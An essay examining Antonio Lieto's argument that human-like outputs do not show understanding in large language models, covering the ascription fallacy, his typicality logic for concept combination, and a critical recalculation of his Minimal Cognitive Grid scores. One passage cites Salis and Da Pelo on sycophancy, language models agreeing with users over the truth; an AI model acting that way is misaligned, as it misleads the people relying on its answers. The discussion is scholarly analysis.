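# Antonio Lieto's criticism of attributing understanding to large language models

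## Why Lieto holds that human-like output does not show understanding

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers often train it further to follow instructions, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. These systems now match people on many tests designed for people, but researchers disagree about what this shows. Antonio Lieto, an Italian cognitive scientist and computer scientist, thinks it shows much less than many in the field suppose. He argues that when a machine gives the answer a person would give, this does not establish that it understands or works as a mind does.

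Lieto, of the University of Salerno, works on commonsense reasoning and on cognitive architectures, which are programs modeled on the mind that combine memory, reasoning and learning in one system. In his book *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* (2021), he holds that to build an artificial mind along biological or cognitive lines, the program's procedures must be equivalent to cognitive processes. His criticism of language models applies that standard to systems whose makers mostly weren't trying to build such a mind.

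### Functional and structural models

Lieto sorts artificial systems by what their designers tried to reproduce. A functional model reproduces what a mind does but not how it does it. In a structural model, the designers also constrain the internal mechanisms to resemble those that cognitive theory attributes to people, which Lieto abbreviates as "function + constraints" in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid* (2022). He illustrated the difference with a bird and a jet in a lecture in Turin in May 2024, *Evitare la trappola comportamentista e la confusione tra sistemi human-like e human-level* ("Avoiding the behaviourist trap and the confusion between human-like and human-level systems"). Both fly, but by different means, so an ornithologist would learn little about how a bird stays up by taking a jet apart.

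The distinction matters because cognitive scientists use programs to test hypotheses about the mechanisms behind human behaviour. They build a program that implements a hypothesised mechanism and compare its behaviour with people's under the same conditions. The result counts for or against the hypothesis only if the program actually contains that mechanism, and a purely functional system does not. In 2022 Lieto made this point about IBM's question-answering system Watson and the Go program AlphaGo, which outperform people but do not help explain how people answer questions or play Go. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), which Lieto co-wrote, extends this conclusion to language models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

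Lieto accepts that such systems can be used to explain a capacity by breaking it down into smaller capacities or by citing its purpose. But he follows the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini in holding that the breakdown comes from the assumptions the modeller built into the program, and that running the program adds nothing to it.

Lieto treats functional and structural models as the ends of a continuum, because neither end is of much use to a modeller. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and Arturo Rosenblueth remarked in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A perfect replica would be as hard to understand as the original, and Lieto adds that biologists would have trouble testing hypotheses even on a complete simulation of the very simple worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1979 that with no constraints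 on the model, any suitably programmed computer will do, while with every possible constraint, the modeller has to reproduce a whole human being. In practice, the modeller has to choose a level of description and enforce the constraints there. Structural likeness is therefore a matter of degree, and always relative to some theory of how people do the task. Lieto's scoring method, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, attempts to measure this likeness.

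The position Lieto opposes grew out of functionalism, which Hilary Putnam proposed in 1960. Functionalism defines a mental state by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever material it occurs in. Some AI researchers drew from it the more radical view that an overall match of inputs and outputs is enough to explain the mind, and Da Pelo and colleagues attack that view. Putnam's own version also requires the right relations among inner states. A functionalist of his kind can therefore agree with Lieto that outputs alone do not show understanding, and still hold that a machine built entirely differently from a human could understand.

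### The argument from equal outputs

Lieto's 2024 slides present the argument as a diagram. In words, it runs as follows.

1. On some task, a machine's output equals a person's output.
2. A competence explains the person's output: an underlying capacity that people draw on when they do the task.
3. Many different mechanisms can produce that same output, and some of them involve nothing like the human competence.
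4. So the equal output gives no licence to credit the machine with the human competence, or to explain the machine's answers by the theory that explains the person's.

Philosophers call the situation in step 3 underdetermination, because the outputs do not determine which mechanism produced them. In *Machine understanding* (2026), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues give a simple example of two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's law, as half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time. The two can give exactly the same answers for times in the table when air friction is negligible. An observer who sees only those answers cannot tell which program computed them from the relation between time and distance and which looked them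 up.

This argument seems right for any single test, and few people on the other side would dispute it. But each new kind of test rules out some candidate mechanisms, so the argument weakens as the tests become more varied, though underdetermination never disappears. For example, if the time requested is missing from the table, LOOK-UP has no entry to return, while EQUATION still produces an answer. Da Pelo and colleagues accept the value of varied tests, since they count error patterns and response times as evidence beyond accuracy, because two systems with equal scores can fail in different ways.

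Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (a capacity) and performance (its expression on a given occasion) allows for a hidden competence as well as a missing one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not follow the wording of the question. Likewise, a language model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions. Lieto's slides include a series of "non human errors" by language models, on negation and temporal reasoning among other things. These errors are good evidence that the models work differently from people but, by the logic of his own argument, poor evidence that they lack every form of the competence.

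Lieto and his co-authors call the mistaken inference from equal outputs to equal competence the ascription fallacy. It is not quite clear who coined the term. Da Pelo and colleagues write of the "so-called" ascription fallacy and cite *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025). Those three argue that matching outputs conceal a mismatch in how judgements arise, but they do not use the phrase in the body of their essay. Lieto had already made the diagnosis in slides that predate the essay he now cites for it by nineteen months. The slides set out the whole inference, label it a "wrong & unjustified reasoning chain", and refer to "the ascription problem".

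He uses the idea to criticise people who credit the machine with the human competence and then, as often happens, interpret its further behaviour on that assumption. On the slides, people who believe the machine has our competence see it outscore us and infer intentions, existential risk and "SkyNet", the hostile computer of the *Terminator* films. The 2026 paper criticises a scientific version of this reasoning, which treats Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained to predict human choices, as a candidate theory of the human mind because its predictions are good.

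### Three claims that are easy to run together

Readers of Lieto can come away with any of three conclusions:

- A match with human performance is weak evidence of understanding.
- Language models do not explain human cognition.
- Language models do not understand.

A person can hold any one of these views without the others. For example, someone might think that language models understand a great deal but that psychologists can learn nothing about people from them.

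Lieto is firmest about explanation. The 2024 slides state that purely functional systems are not computational models of cognition because they have no explanatory power for the natural system. The 2022 article is more careful, denying only that such systems directly explain mechanisms, and the 2026 paper repeats the denial for current language models. Given his account of how a program can support a hypothesis, this conclusion follows for any model not built to embody a hypothesis about human thinking. Research on a model's internal workings could still, in principle, reveal an unplanned likeness.

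Lieto says that behavioural performances are "not sufficient" to ascribe cognitive faculties, and that behavioural tests such as Turing's reveal little about a system's underlying competence. Evidence can be insufficient without being weak, however. Doctors take temperatures even though a fever is not sufficient to diagnose influenza. Some scientists have gone further than Lieto and recommended treating behaviour as no evidence for a cognitive capacity unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, restates that rule in terms of probabilities and argues that it has absurd consequences, as do versions that treat behaviour as only weak evidence. The objection matters in practice because safety evaluators test behaviour to find capacities such as deception. It would apply to Lieto's view only if "not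 sufficient" were taken to mean "worthless", and the 2026 paper counts both performance and structure as evidence.

Lieto comes close to asserting that language models do not understand, but does not quite say so. He comes closest in the 2026 paper, where he and his co-authors decline to call such systems "cognitive" in a structural sense, to the extent that the systems fail to explain how people retrieve information, reason and plan. With those two qualifications, this repeats the claim about explanation. Lieto uses looser wording in a 2026 newsletter post, *Minimal Cognitive Grid*, where he describes the language models he and his colleagues compared with Centaur as "non cognitive systems". If outputs cannot show that a system has cognition, comparing them cannot rule it out either, so the label has to rest on the structural definition alone.

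Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk over a network of words and list seven differences between human and machine judgement, from grounding in perception to a stake in the outcome. They conclude flatly that language models form no beliefs and have no model of the world. Lieto's argument does not establish this, and theirs is open to question. Calling the output a random walk does not explain what computes the probabilities at each step, and a model of the world, if there is one, would be in that computation. Chen and colleagues report that researchers who decode the internal states of trained systems often believe they have found such models.

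The 2026 paper states in a footnote that structural similarity would not be enough to attribute cognition to a system. Both function and structure are necessary for realistic cognitive plausibility, the degree to which a system could serve as a model of human cognition. A program that faithfully copied human working memory but could do little with it would not be cognitively plausible in this sense.

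### Could a machine understand in its own way?

The jet is a problematic example because it does fly. Its mechanism differs from a bird's, so it explains bird flight poorly, but its flight is still real. If understanding is like flying in this respect, then a model's differences from people determine its explanatory adequacy, its capacity to explain how people perform a task, but not whether it understands. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, count it as a bias to dismiss a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one.

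In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the point furthest, defending the view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They imagine aliens with perfect memory who conclude that humans have no minds because humans cannot recall what happened 742 days ago. The aliens wrongly treat their own abilities as the standard for having a mind, and Cappelen and Dever think people make the same mistake about language models. They also object to the step from "this is autocompletion" to "this is just autocompletion", which they compare to calling a van Gogh just pigment in oil.

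That second complaint largely does not apply to Lieto, who does not argue that a low-level description rules out a higher-level one. The aliens are a harder problem for him, because if cognition in general required likeness to human mechanisms, no alien could have it, however able. He also cannot dismiss Cappelen and Dever as functionalists, since they say that they are not and that their argument does not presuppose functionalism. His best answer is to challenge the plain observations they start from, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. To Lieto, this already attributes understanding to ChatGPT, and the dispute is over whether the output justifies that. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to defending such observations, so the disagreement is about whether one can simply see that a system understands, as one seems to with people,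 or has to infer it.

Chen and colleagues offer a way to test the objection without taking a position on whether ChatGPT understands. They distinguish ability-based accounts, which equate understanding with performance or a suitable range of it, from model-based accounts, which equate it with something inside the system, such as a representation of how the parts of the subject depend on one another. In their example, LOOK-UP scores 83% on an assessment and EQUATION scores 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. A scientist who equates understanding with benchmark scores will prefer LOOK-UP, and one who looks at internal structure will prefer EQUATION.

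If an ability-based account is right, Lieto's argument does not apply, because broad enough success would itself be understanding and there would be no hidden mechanism to infer. If a model-based account is right, he is correct that outputs do not settle whether a system understands. But understanding would then depend on an internal grasp of the subject, and EQUATION has the law of falling bodies whether or not it computes anything as a person would. Neither account makes understanding depend on likeness to human processing. Chen and colleagues allow for further requirements, such as the right causal history or conscious experience, which could exclude language models, though for reasons other than Lieto's.

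Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), separates "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system is implemented, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend less on architecture. Lieto's argument is strongest if understanding is deep. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly concludes that arguments of this type, which offer another causal explanation for human-like behaviour, strongly challenge the most generous attributions of mind but do not conclusively refute all of them.

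Lieto concedes most of this objection in his reply. In the last of his 2024 slides, he allows that functionalist AI can explore "possible minds", systems that show our capacities in a different way, provided that people avoid the ascription problem when they talk of intentionality or consciousness. But he still puts the burden of proof on anyone who credits a language model with some non-human understanding. They have to say what that understanding consists in, without borrowing the account from human psychology. This demand is reasonable, and a model-based account could in principle meet it.

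Salis and Da Pelo, two of Lieto's co-authors on the 2026 paper, have tried to say what any mind would need. In *Chatting with LLMs* (2026), they propose a "minimal cognitive core" of perception, inference and action, coupled to an environment. An octopus or an alien could meet this standard, so the proposal does not measure every mind against the human one. They argue that a text-only language model running alone does not meet it, because the model has access only to its training data and not to a world against which it could correct its representations. They also cite sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as a symptom of a design that prioritises pleasing people over commitment to the truth.

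This answers the objection better than the argument from equal outputs can, but it needs an extra premise, that cognition requires perceiving and acting. Cappelen and Dever reject the demand for embodiment outright. The proposal also covers fewer systems than its conclusion suggests. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the same model with access to tools, the internet or a human prompter, and they note that some language models now drive robots. A model that runs code, reads the error message and tries again has at least some contact with something that can prove it wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that such additions make a system more convincing without bringing it closer to knowing anything. Salis and Da Pelo allow that embodied or multimodal designs might ease the problem if they give the system real engagement with the world and not merely more kinds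 of input.

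## ChatGPT, common sense and the combining of concepts

Lieto is blunter with the general public than in his academic papers. In *La revolución tecnológica de la inteligencia artificial*, Cornelio Marí's (2025) interview with him for the journal *Emerging Trends in Education*, he recalled an Italian television poll from around 1990 that asked people to name the most intelligent animal. They chose the parrot, which he attributed to its ability to copy speech. He thinks people now make the same mistake about ChatGPT and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, which he says generate words as parrots do, without really understanding them. He does not deny understanding so flatly in his 2026 paper.

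The anecdote explains why fluency impresses people, but it is poor evidence about the machines, because a chatbot, unlike a parrot, can usually answer questions about what it says. To defend the comparison, Lieto has to appeal to something other than the words themselves, and he does so later in the interview by repeating his argument about differing mechanisms.

### "They are only words"

Lieto had already made this case at more length in *Sono solo parole* ("They are only words"), a guide to ChatGPT for Italian readers written with Tommaso Caselli, Malvina Nissim and Viviana Patti. At the time, the free version ran on GPT-3.5 and paying users could switch to GPT-4. Lieto and his colleagues note that training on computer code seems to have enabled these models to take simple steps of reasoning, but they say they do not mean that the models have acquired a capacity to reason. The models reproduce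 output that a human would have needed reasoning to produce, and to infer more would be what Lieto now calls the ascription fallacy.

The four authors also offered an explanation for hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that chatbots sometimes make, often with invented references. They argued that a language model has no formal notion of truth, only a probabilistic substitute for it, so it cannot check whether a sentence is true before producing it. They thought the weakness was worst in questions of logic, even elementary ones.

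GPT-4 avoided many of the mistakes that critics had collected from earlier models. Caselli and colleagues attributed part of this improvement to human annotators who revised the system's answers, and complained that this makes the underlying neural network hard to judge. Lieto similarly told Cornelio Marí in 2025 that the system learns from people which answers are right, whereas a person can reorganise her own knowledge to make room for new concepts.

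This was a fair complaint about a commercial product whose training data the company did not disclose, but it cannot explain success on problems that nobody had answered beforehand. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where they had to apply whatever they had learned from people to new problems.

### Common sense as reasoning from what is typical

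Lieto uses "common sense" to mean a kind of inference more than a stock of facts. In *Cognitive heuristics for commonsense reasoning in the next generation of AI systems*, his slides for a lecture in Riga, he counts all non-deductive inference as commonsense reasoning. A deductive conclusion still follows when premises are added, whereas a commonsense conclusion is provisional. If we are told that someone is an athlete, we assume that she is fit, because athletes typically are. We withdraw the assumption if we then learn that she is a sumo wrestler, but keep it if we learn that she is bald.

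The slides list "lack of commonsense reasoning" among the problems of GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and cite a set of tests from New York University. One slide is dated April 2021, so the criticism concerns a model several generations old.

Lieto's alternative is to build the inference into the program. His example in Riga was DUAL-PECCS, which he wrote with Daniele Radicioni and Valentina Rho to identify things from short descriptions. Given "the big fish eating plankton", a fast process compares the description with typical cases and known examples, and selects the whale. A slower process then checks a store of definitions, rejects that answer because whales are not fish, and selects the whale shark. The two stages follow a psychological theory that divides thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, controlled ones. Lieto reports a 77% to 89% match with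 human categorisation on 112 descriptions that the team had also tested on 45 people, and adds that other AI systems did far worse. The comparison with those systems is now dated, as is GPT-3, but the program's two stages still correspond to the psychological theory.

### How the logic makes a pet fish

Lieto's main example of common sense is combining concepts. A typical pet is furry and warm and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is none of these. Osherson and Smith argued from such cases in 1981 that prototypes, our representations of typical members of a category, do not combine in any simple way. Yet people combine concepts all the time, including ones they have never seen together.

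Lieto and Pozzato (2018), in *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination*, propose a logic that handles this case. The modeller first writes down any rule without exceptions (here, that all fish live in water), then lists the typical properties, each with a degree of belief above 0.5. One concept is the head, the dominant element of the combination ("fish" in "pet fish"), and the other is the modifier.

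| Concept | Typical property | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Fish (head) | not affectionate | 0.8 |
| Fish (head) | greyish | 0.6 |
| Fish (head) | scaly | 0.9 |
| Fish (head) | not warm | 0.8 |
| Pet (modifier) | lives out of water | 0.9 |
| Pet (modifier) | affectionate | 0.8 |
| Pet (modifier) | warm | 0.8 |

The procedure then works as follows.

1. It lists every way of accepting or rejecting the seven properties, which gives 2⁷ = 128 scenarios. The probability of a scenario is the product of the degrees of the accepted properties and, for each rejected property, one minus its degree.
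2. It removes the contradictory scenarios. A pet fish cannot be both warm and not warm, or live out of water when all fish live in it. The most probable scenario accepts all seven properties, at 19.907%, and it goes at this point, as does everything else down to 0.164%.
3. It takes the remaining scenarios in order of probability and discards any that side with the modifier against the head, for example by making the pet fish warm.
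4. It also discards as trivial any scenario that keeps all the properties of the head, because a pet fish would then be just a typical fish.

These rules eliminate all four consistent scenarios with a probability of 0.138% and all but one of the four with a probability of 0.092%. The remaining scenario includes "not affectionate", "scaly" and "not warm" and excludes the other four properties, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.00092. The pet fish is therefore still scaly but no longer grey. The procedure uses the probability only to rank scenarios, so a small value does not indicate doubt about the answer.

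Lieto and Pozzato (2021), in *What cognitive research can do for AI*, stress that the result needs typicality, degrees of belief, and the rule about heads and modifiers, all three together. The rule comes from psychological research on how people combine concepts. They also describe a program that uses the logic to invent objects. When asked for something graspable that cuts, it combined a stone with a shelf into something like a crude knife with a wooden handle.

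The reason "greyish" disappeared makes the pet fish result less impressive. The rule against trivial scenarios forces out at least one property of the fish, and "greyish" had the lowest degree of belief. The logic contains nothing about the colours of fish that people keep at home. When Lieto and Pozzato repeat the exercise with "greyish" and "scaly" both at 0.8, the procedure returns a tie between a scaly fish that is not grey and a grey fish without scales. They call this an acceptable compromise, and say that the logic fails only if the unwanted property has the highest degree of all. But with "greyish" at 0.7, "scaly" at 0.65 and everything else as in the table, the procedure keeps the grey and drops the scales, although 0.7 is not the highest degree.

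On their account, the typical pet fish is also red, a property that comes from neither "pet" nor "fish". The modeller has to add it, which the logic permits. The modeller also chooses which of the combined concepts is the head. For "anti-hero", they choose "villain", although the word suggests "hero".

Much of the common sense is in the inputs, so the example is poor evidence that the logic has something GPT-3 lacked. This doesn't refute a structural model of how people combine what they already know.

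The same logic also reproduces a well-known human error. Most people who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The logic gives "feminist bank teller" a score of 1.56 and "bank teller" a score of 0. Lieto counts errors shared with humans as evidence that a system resembles human cognition, but this error follows almost directly from the inputs, because Lieto and Pozzato gave their typical feminist several of Linda's traits and their typical bank teller none.

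### From a stone lion to GPT-4o

The logic also extends to metaphor. Lieto and Pozzato combine "stone", as head, with "lion". Stones are typically hard, greyish and inclined to roll, and lions are yellowish and have tails. Of the 32 scenarios, the procedure selects one in which the stone lion is hard, has the stone's greyish colour rather than the lion's yellowish one, and has the lion's tail.

METCL, which Lieto and colleagues published in 2025, applies this kind of logic to metaphors in general. It follows the categorisation theory of metaphor, in which "my lawyer is a shark" places the lawyer in an improvised category of vicious, aggressive beings. Only the relevant properties of sharks carry over to the lawyer, which excludes properties such as having fins.

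Lieto and his co-authors offer METCL as evidence that language models benefit from such a component. In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) cite its effect on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, which classified metaphors without seeing worked examples. METCL raised GPT-4o's precision (the share of its classifications that were correct) from 37.58% to 55.33% and its recall (the share of the correct classifications that it found) from 33.69% to 49.94%.

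These gains are large, and they show that GPT-4o, prompted in that way, was not already making full use of the information METCL supplied. They are little evidence about understanding, because a system can understand a metaphor and still label it differently from the people who built the test, and by Lieto's own argument a better score does not establish how the system produced its answers. Attributing the gains to typicality would require comparing METCL's help with equally detailed hints from a source that ignores typicality.

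Performance on metaphor also depends heavily on the task. In a test described in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023), GPT-4 came close to human level at choosing the better of two interpretations of a metaphor. Crowd workers had written the metaphors, and the collection appeared nine months after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Choosing between two readings is easier than classifying without options, so this result is compatible with GPT-4o's poor baseline. Both results are old, and Donvito and Lieto acknowledge that no one had systematically assessed newer systems such as GPT 5.2 on these tasks.

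### Common sense in newer models

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) seems at first to support Lieto's charge that these models have weak common sense. The study compared 35 models with 2,046 people on 4,407 statements. Each participant, human or model, judged whether a statement was true and whether most other people would agree with it. The score combined how often participants agreed with the human majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's opinion. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person, and the best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people.

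Nguyen and colleagues, however, use "common sense" differently from Lieto. They measure agreement with a community, so a respondent can lose marks for doubting that "eighty percent of success is showing up", a saying that only 12 of 21 raters accepted. Flan-T5-XXL, a small open model, scored above the human median, while the much more capable Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third of people. Given this ranking, the test probably does not measure the models' ability to draw and withdraw conclusions.

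Research on pairs of nouns is closer to the pet fish example. In an article republished by the Sun Journal, a researcher on language and meaning describes a test of language models using 1,789 noun pairs that people had already rated for how much sense they make. For example, "beach ball" makes sense to English speakers, but "ball beach" does not. People rated "cake apple" about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, while every model tested rated it between 2 and 4. Giving the models worked examples improved their results a little, and asking a simple yes-or-no question improved them more. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best with the yes-or-no question, but still did much worse than people.

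The models' main error here was to classify combinations as meaningful too readily. For example, a beach covered with balls could be a "ball beach", but nobody calls it that. This differs from human judgement, but it is an odd criticism of systems accused of being unable to combine concepts. The typicality logic, which Lieto and Pozzato use to invent a villain who is a chair, would not pass the test either, because it is designed to produce a combination whenever it can.

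The most recent evidence is much more favourable to the models. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. They built these from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

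The drop matters for Lieto's argument because a system that understands why an answer is right should still give it when the wording changes slightly. But errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the remaining weakness is in seeing rather than in reasoning from what is typical. People also make mistakes when they answer many versions of the same question, so the 86% should be compared with human results under the same rule.

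### Which claims have dated

The claims about performance no longer fit newer models. "Lack of commonsense reasoning" may have been a fair summary of GPT-3's answers, but not of models that get nearly all of these easy questions right. The same goes for the failures in elementary logic that Caselli and colleagues described, and for their statement that ChatGPT has no live access to the web. Lieto told Cornelio Marí that systems for images are not the same as systems for language, but this was already out of date when he said it, since GPT-4's training data included both. His advice to use chatbots only on subjects one already knows has lasted better, since even the best models are not fully consistent on easy questions.

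Language models do not learn language as a child does, through social contact and several senses at once. Perfect scores on every test would not change that, nor would they disprove Lieto's claim that such systems cannot explain human thought.

The claim that these systems have no notion of truth is harder to assess. Predicting the next word does not require a model to check whether a sentence is true, but this does not settle what a trained network represents internally. Neither does the description of text generation as a random walk, Lieto's denial of "real comprehension", or the comparison with parrots.

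## Scoring language models on analogy and metaphor

The argument from equal outputs is only a warning against a bad inference. Lieto proposed the Minimal Cognitive Grid in his 2021 book to measure how closely a system resembles a human mind. The grid has three dimensions. The functional/structural ratio compares a system's functional parts with its structural ones. Generality is the range of mental abilities the system covers. Performance match is how closely the system matches people in accuracy, errors and response times.

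In May 2026, Donvito and Lieto added formulas to the grid and used them to compare language models, as a group, with three other systems that handle analogy or metaphor. The language models came last. The Structure-Mapping Engine, published in 1989, finds analogies between two descriptions written in logic. CogSketch runs the same engine on drawings, which it first converts into symbolic descriptions. METCL is Lieto's own metaphor program.

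### Two theories, six constraints

Donvito and Lieto use two theories to rate structural similarity. In Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people understand an analogy by matching the relations between objects, regardless of what the objects are like. For example, a resistor reduces the current in a circuit as a narrow barrier reduces the flow of people into a subway, even though electrons don't resemble passengers. The second theory is the categorization theory of metaphor, on which METCL is based.

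Donvito and Lieto take four constraints from the first theory and two from the second. They test every system on all six, so that they do not judge it only by the theory its designers preferred.

| Constraint | Example | Weight | Systems credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping | If the sun corresponds to an atom's nucleus, it cannot also correspond to an electron. | 0.1 | Structure-Mapping Engine, CogSketch |
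| Parallel connectivity | If "the planet orbits the sun" matches "the electron orbits the nucleus", then the planet must match the electron and the sun the nucleus. | 0.1 | Structure-Mapping Engine, CogSketch |
| Systematicity | In comparing water flow with heat flow, "a difference in pressure causes the flow" is a better match than the isolated fact that one vessel is wider. | 0.3 | Structure-Mapping Engine, CogSketch |
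| Inferential projection | From the water example, one infers that a difference in temperature drives heat from hot coffee to an ice cube. | 0.1 | Structure-Mapping Engine, CogSketch, language models |
| Categorization | "My job is a jail" puts the job in a category of things that confine people. | 0.3 | METCL |
| Property selection | The job takes on the jail's lack of freedom but not its barred windows. | 0.1 | METCL |

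A system scores 1 for a constraint if it implements the mechanism and 0 if it does not. Anything it achieves by other means counts as functional.

### Working out the score

The structural score S is the sum of the weights of the constraints a system meets, and the functional score is 1 − S. The ratio is then

(1 − S) / (S + 0.01)

where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. Language models meet one constraint of weight 0.1, so their ratio is 0.9/0.11, or 8.18. Because a high ratio is bad, Donvito and Lieto convert it into a structural index between 0 and 1, which works out as 1/(1 + ratio). For language models this is 0.109, so the calculation ends up very close to S itself.

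They measure generality across five domains from a standard psychological classification of human abilities. Four are cognitive (quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing and language) and the fifth combines sensory and motor abilities. A system scores 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. Generality is half the average of the four cognitive scores plus half the sensory and motor score. Language models score 1 in each cognitive domain and 0 in the fifth, so their generality score is 0.5.

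Performance match has three parts:

- Accuracy is 1/(1 + |gap|), where the gap is the difference between the system's accuracy and people's.
- Errors count as 1 if the system tends to fail where people fail, and 0 if it does not.
- Time is 1/(1 + d), where d is the difference in response time as a proportion of the human time.

The published figures leave out time for lack of data. They give accuracy and errors equal weight, or use accuracy alone where nobody has compared the errors. For example, Llama solved 88% of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, against a human baseline of 73.3%. This gives it an accuracy score of 0.872. Donvito and Lieto judged its error score to be 0, so the average is 0.436. Nine such results for various language models average 0.578.

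The total gives the structural index half the weight and the other two dimensions a quarter each. For language models, the total is 0.5 × 0.109 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.578 = 0.324.

| System | Structural index | Generality | Performance match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| Structure-Mapping Engine | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
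| Language models | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

There is a good case for the two leaders as models of human analogy. Together, they solved 44 of 48 Raven's problems, and the four they missed were among the six that people find hardest. On 20 geometric analogies, they always chose the answer that most people chose, and the problems that took people longer also required more processing by the program (a correlation of 0.59 or 0.75, depending on its settings). However, the match of 0.923 is based on Raven's test alone, and Donvito and Lieto acknowledge that a broader evaluation might lower it.

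### Do the structural scores follow the rule?

Donvito and Lieto credit language models with only one constraint, inferential projection, and that credit is doubtful. They write that the models do not implement inferential projection as structure-mapping theory defines it, because the models build no explicit mappings between domains. They award the point because the models' behaviour is equivalent. By their own rule, equivalent behaviour without the mechanism is functional and should score 0, which would reduce the total to about 0.27. Awarding the point infers a mechanism from outputs, which is surprising given Lieto's criticism of attributing understanding to language models.

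METCL has the opposite problem. Donvito and Lieto argue in the text that it satisfies inferential projection, but they score it 0 for this in the table. If it had received that point, its total would be 0.462.

They deny that language models have one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity, partly because nothing in the architecture enforces them and partly because of how the models behave. GPT-4 and related models often chose the wrong completion when the alternatives were easily confused, and models' answers varied more when researchers reworded the question. These failures are fair evidence against a strict rule like the one in the Structure-Mapping Engine, which discards any match that breaks it. They are weaker evidence against a mechanism that works imperfectly, because a model can have an ability that its answers don't always show.

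The systematicity score matters most because that constraint has a weight of 0.3. One study found signs of systematicity in GPT-3, but other researchers disputed its methods. Donvito and Lieto call the question open and enter a "preliminary" score against the models. If they had entered a 1, the total for language models would be about 0.47, well above METCL's published score.

Their sensitivity analysis does not address this, because it varies only the weights, not the ones and zeros. They raised and lowered the weight of each constraint by 30%, rescaling the others, and the structural ranking never changed. Language models could not have overtaken the Structure-Mapping Engine under any weights, because the only constraint they meet is one that it also meets. The order of METCL and the Structure-Mapping Engine is less secure, because raising the weight of categorization by 40% would put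 METCL ahead on structure.

### Why better answers barely help

The performance data are old, coming from Llama, Flan-T5, ChatGPT and OpenAI models no newer than GPT-4o. The GPT-4o label itself seems to be a mistake, since the text reports the same results for GPT-4. The table also lists GPT-3's letter-string result under GPT-3.5.

Newer models would gain little, however, because a system loses points for any difference from human accuracy, even if it is more accurate than people. In one test, people and models had to pick which of four ten-sentence stories was analogous to another. People were right 72.5% of the time and GPT-4 66.5%, which gives GPT-4 an accuracy score of 0.943. A model that was always right would score only 0.784. If a language model answered every question correctly in all nine results and its error scores stayed the same, its total would rise only from 0.324 to 0.337.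 If it matched human accuracy exactly, its total would be 0.360, still below METCL.

This is reasonable in a measure of human likeness, because a calculator that never makes mistakes is a poor model of a person doing arithmetic. But it means the models' last place is weak evidence of how well they handle analogies.

The way the score treats errors is harder to defend. Flan-T5 got 45% on a test where people got 85.7%, and its performance match is 0.711. GPT-4 came closer to people on the one-sentence stories, with 89.1% to their 96%, but its match is 0.468. Flan-T5 scores higher only because nobody had compared its errors with people's.

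The evidence for GPT-4's mark for errors on the stories is also weak. Donvito and Lieto argue that its accuracy fell much more than people's as the stories grew longer, but from one sentence to thirty, GPT-4 lost 28 points and people lost 23. They mark Llama's errors on Raven's test as unlike human ones, even though they report that Llama, like people, did worse on more complex matrices. If they had marked those errors as humanlike, Llama would have scored 0.936 on the test, more than the Structure-Mapping Engine.

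Letter-string problems provide better evidence. In a typical problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver must say what "d e f g" becomes. Among people's wrong answers, 38.59% followed a plausible rule that the researchers had not intended, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 5.81% for GPT-3. GPT-4's errors were therefore closer to human errors than GPT-3's were, but still different.

### Where newer models stand

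The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) summarises two studies that compared language models with people and got different results. In one, people generally coped when the researchers shuffled the alphabet in letter-string problems or moved the blank in a grid of digits, but GPT models struggled with both changes. In the other, Claude 3 matched people on an analogy task involving the meanings of words, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not.

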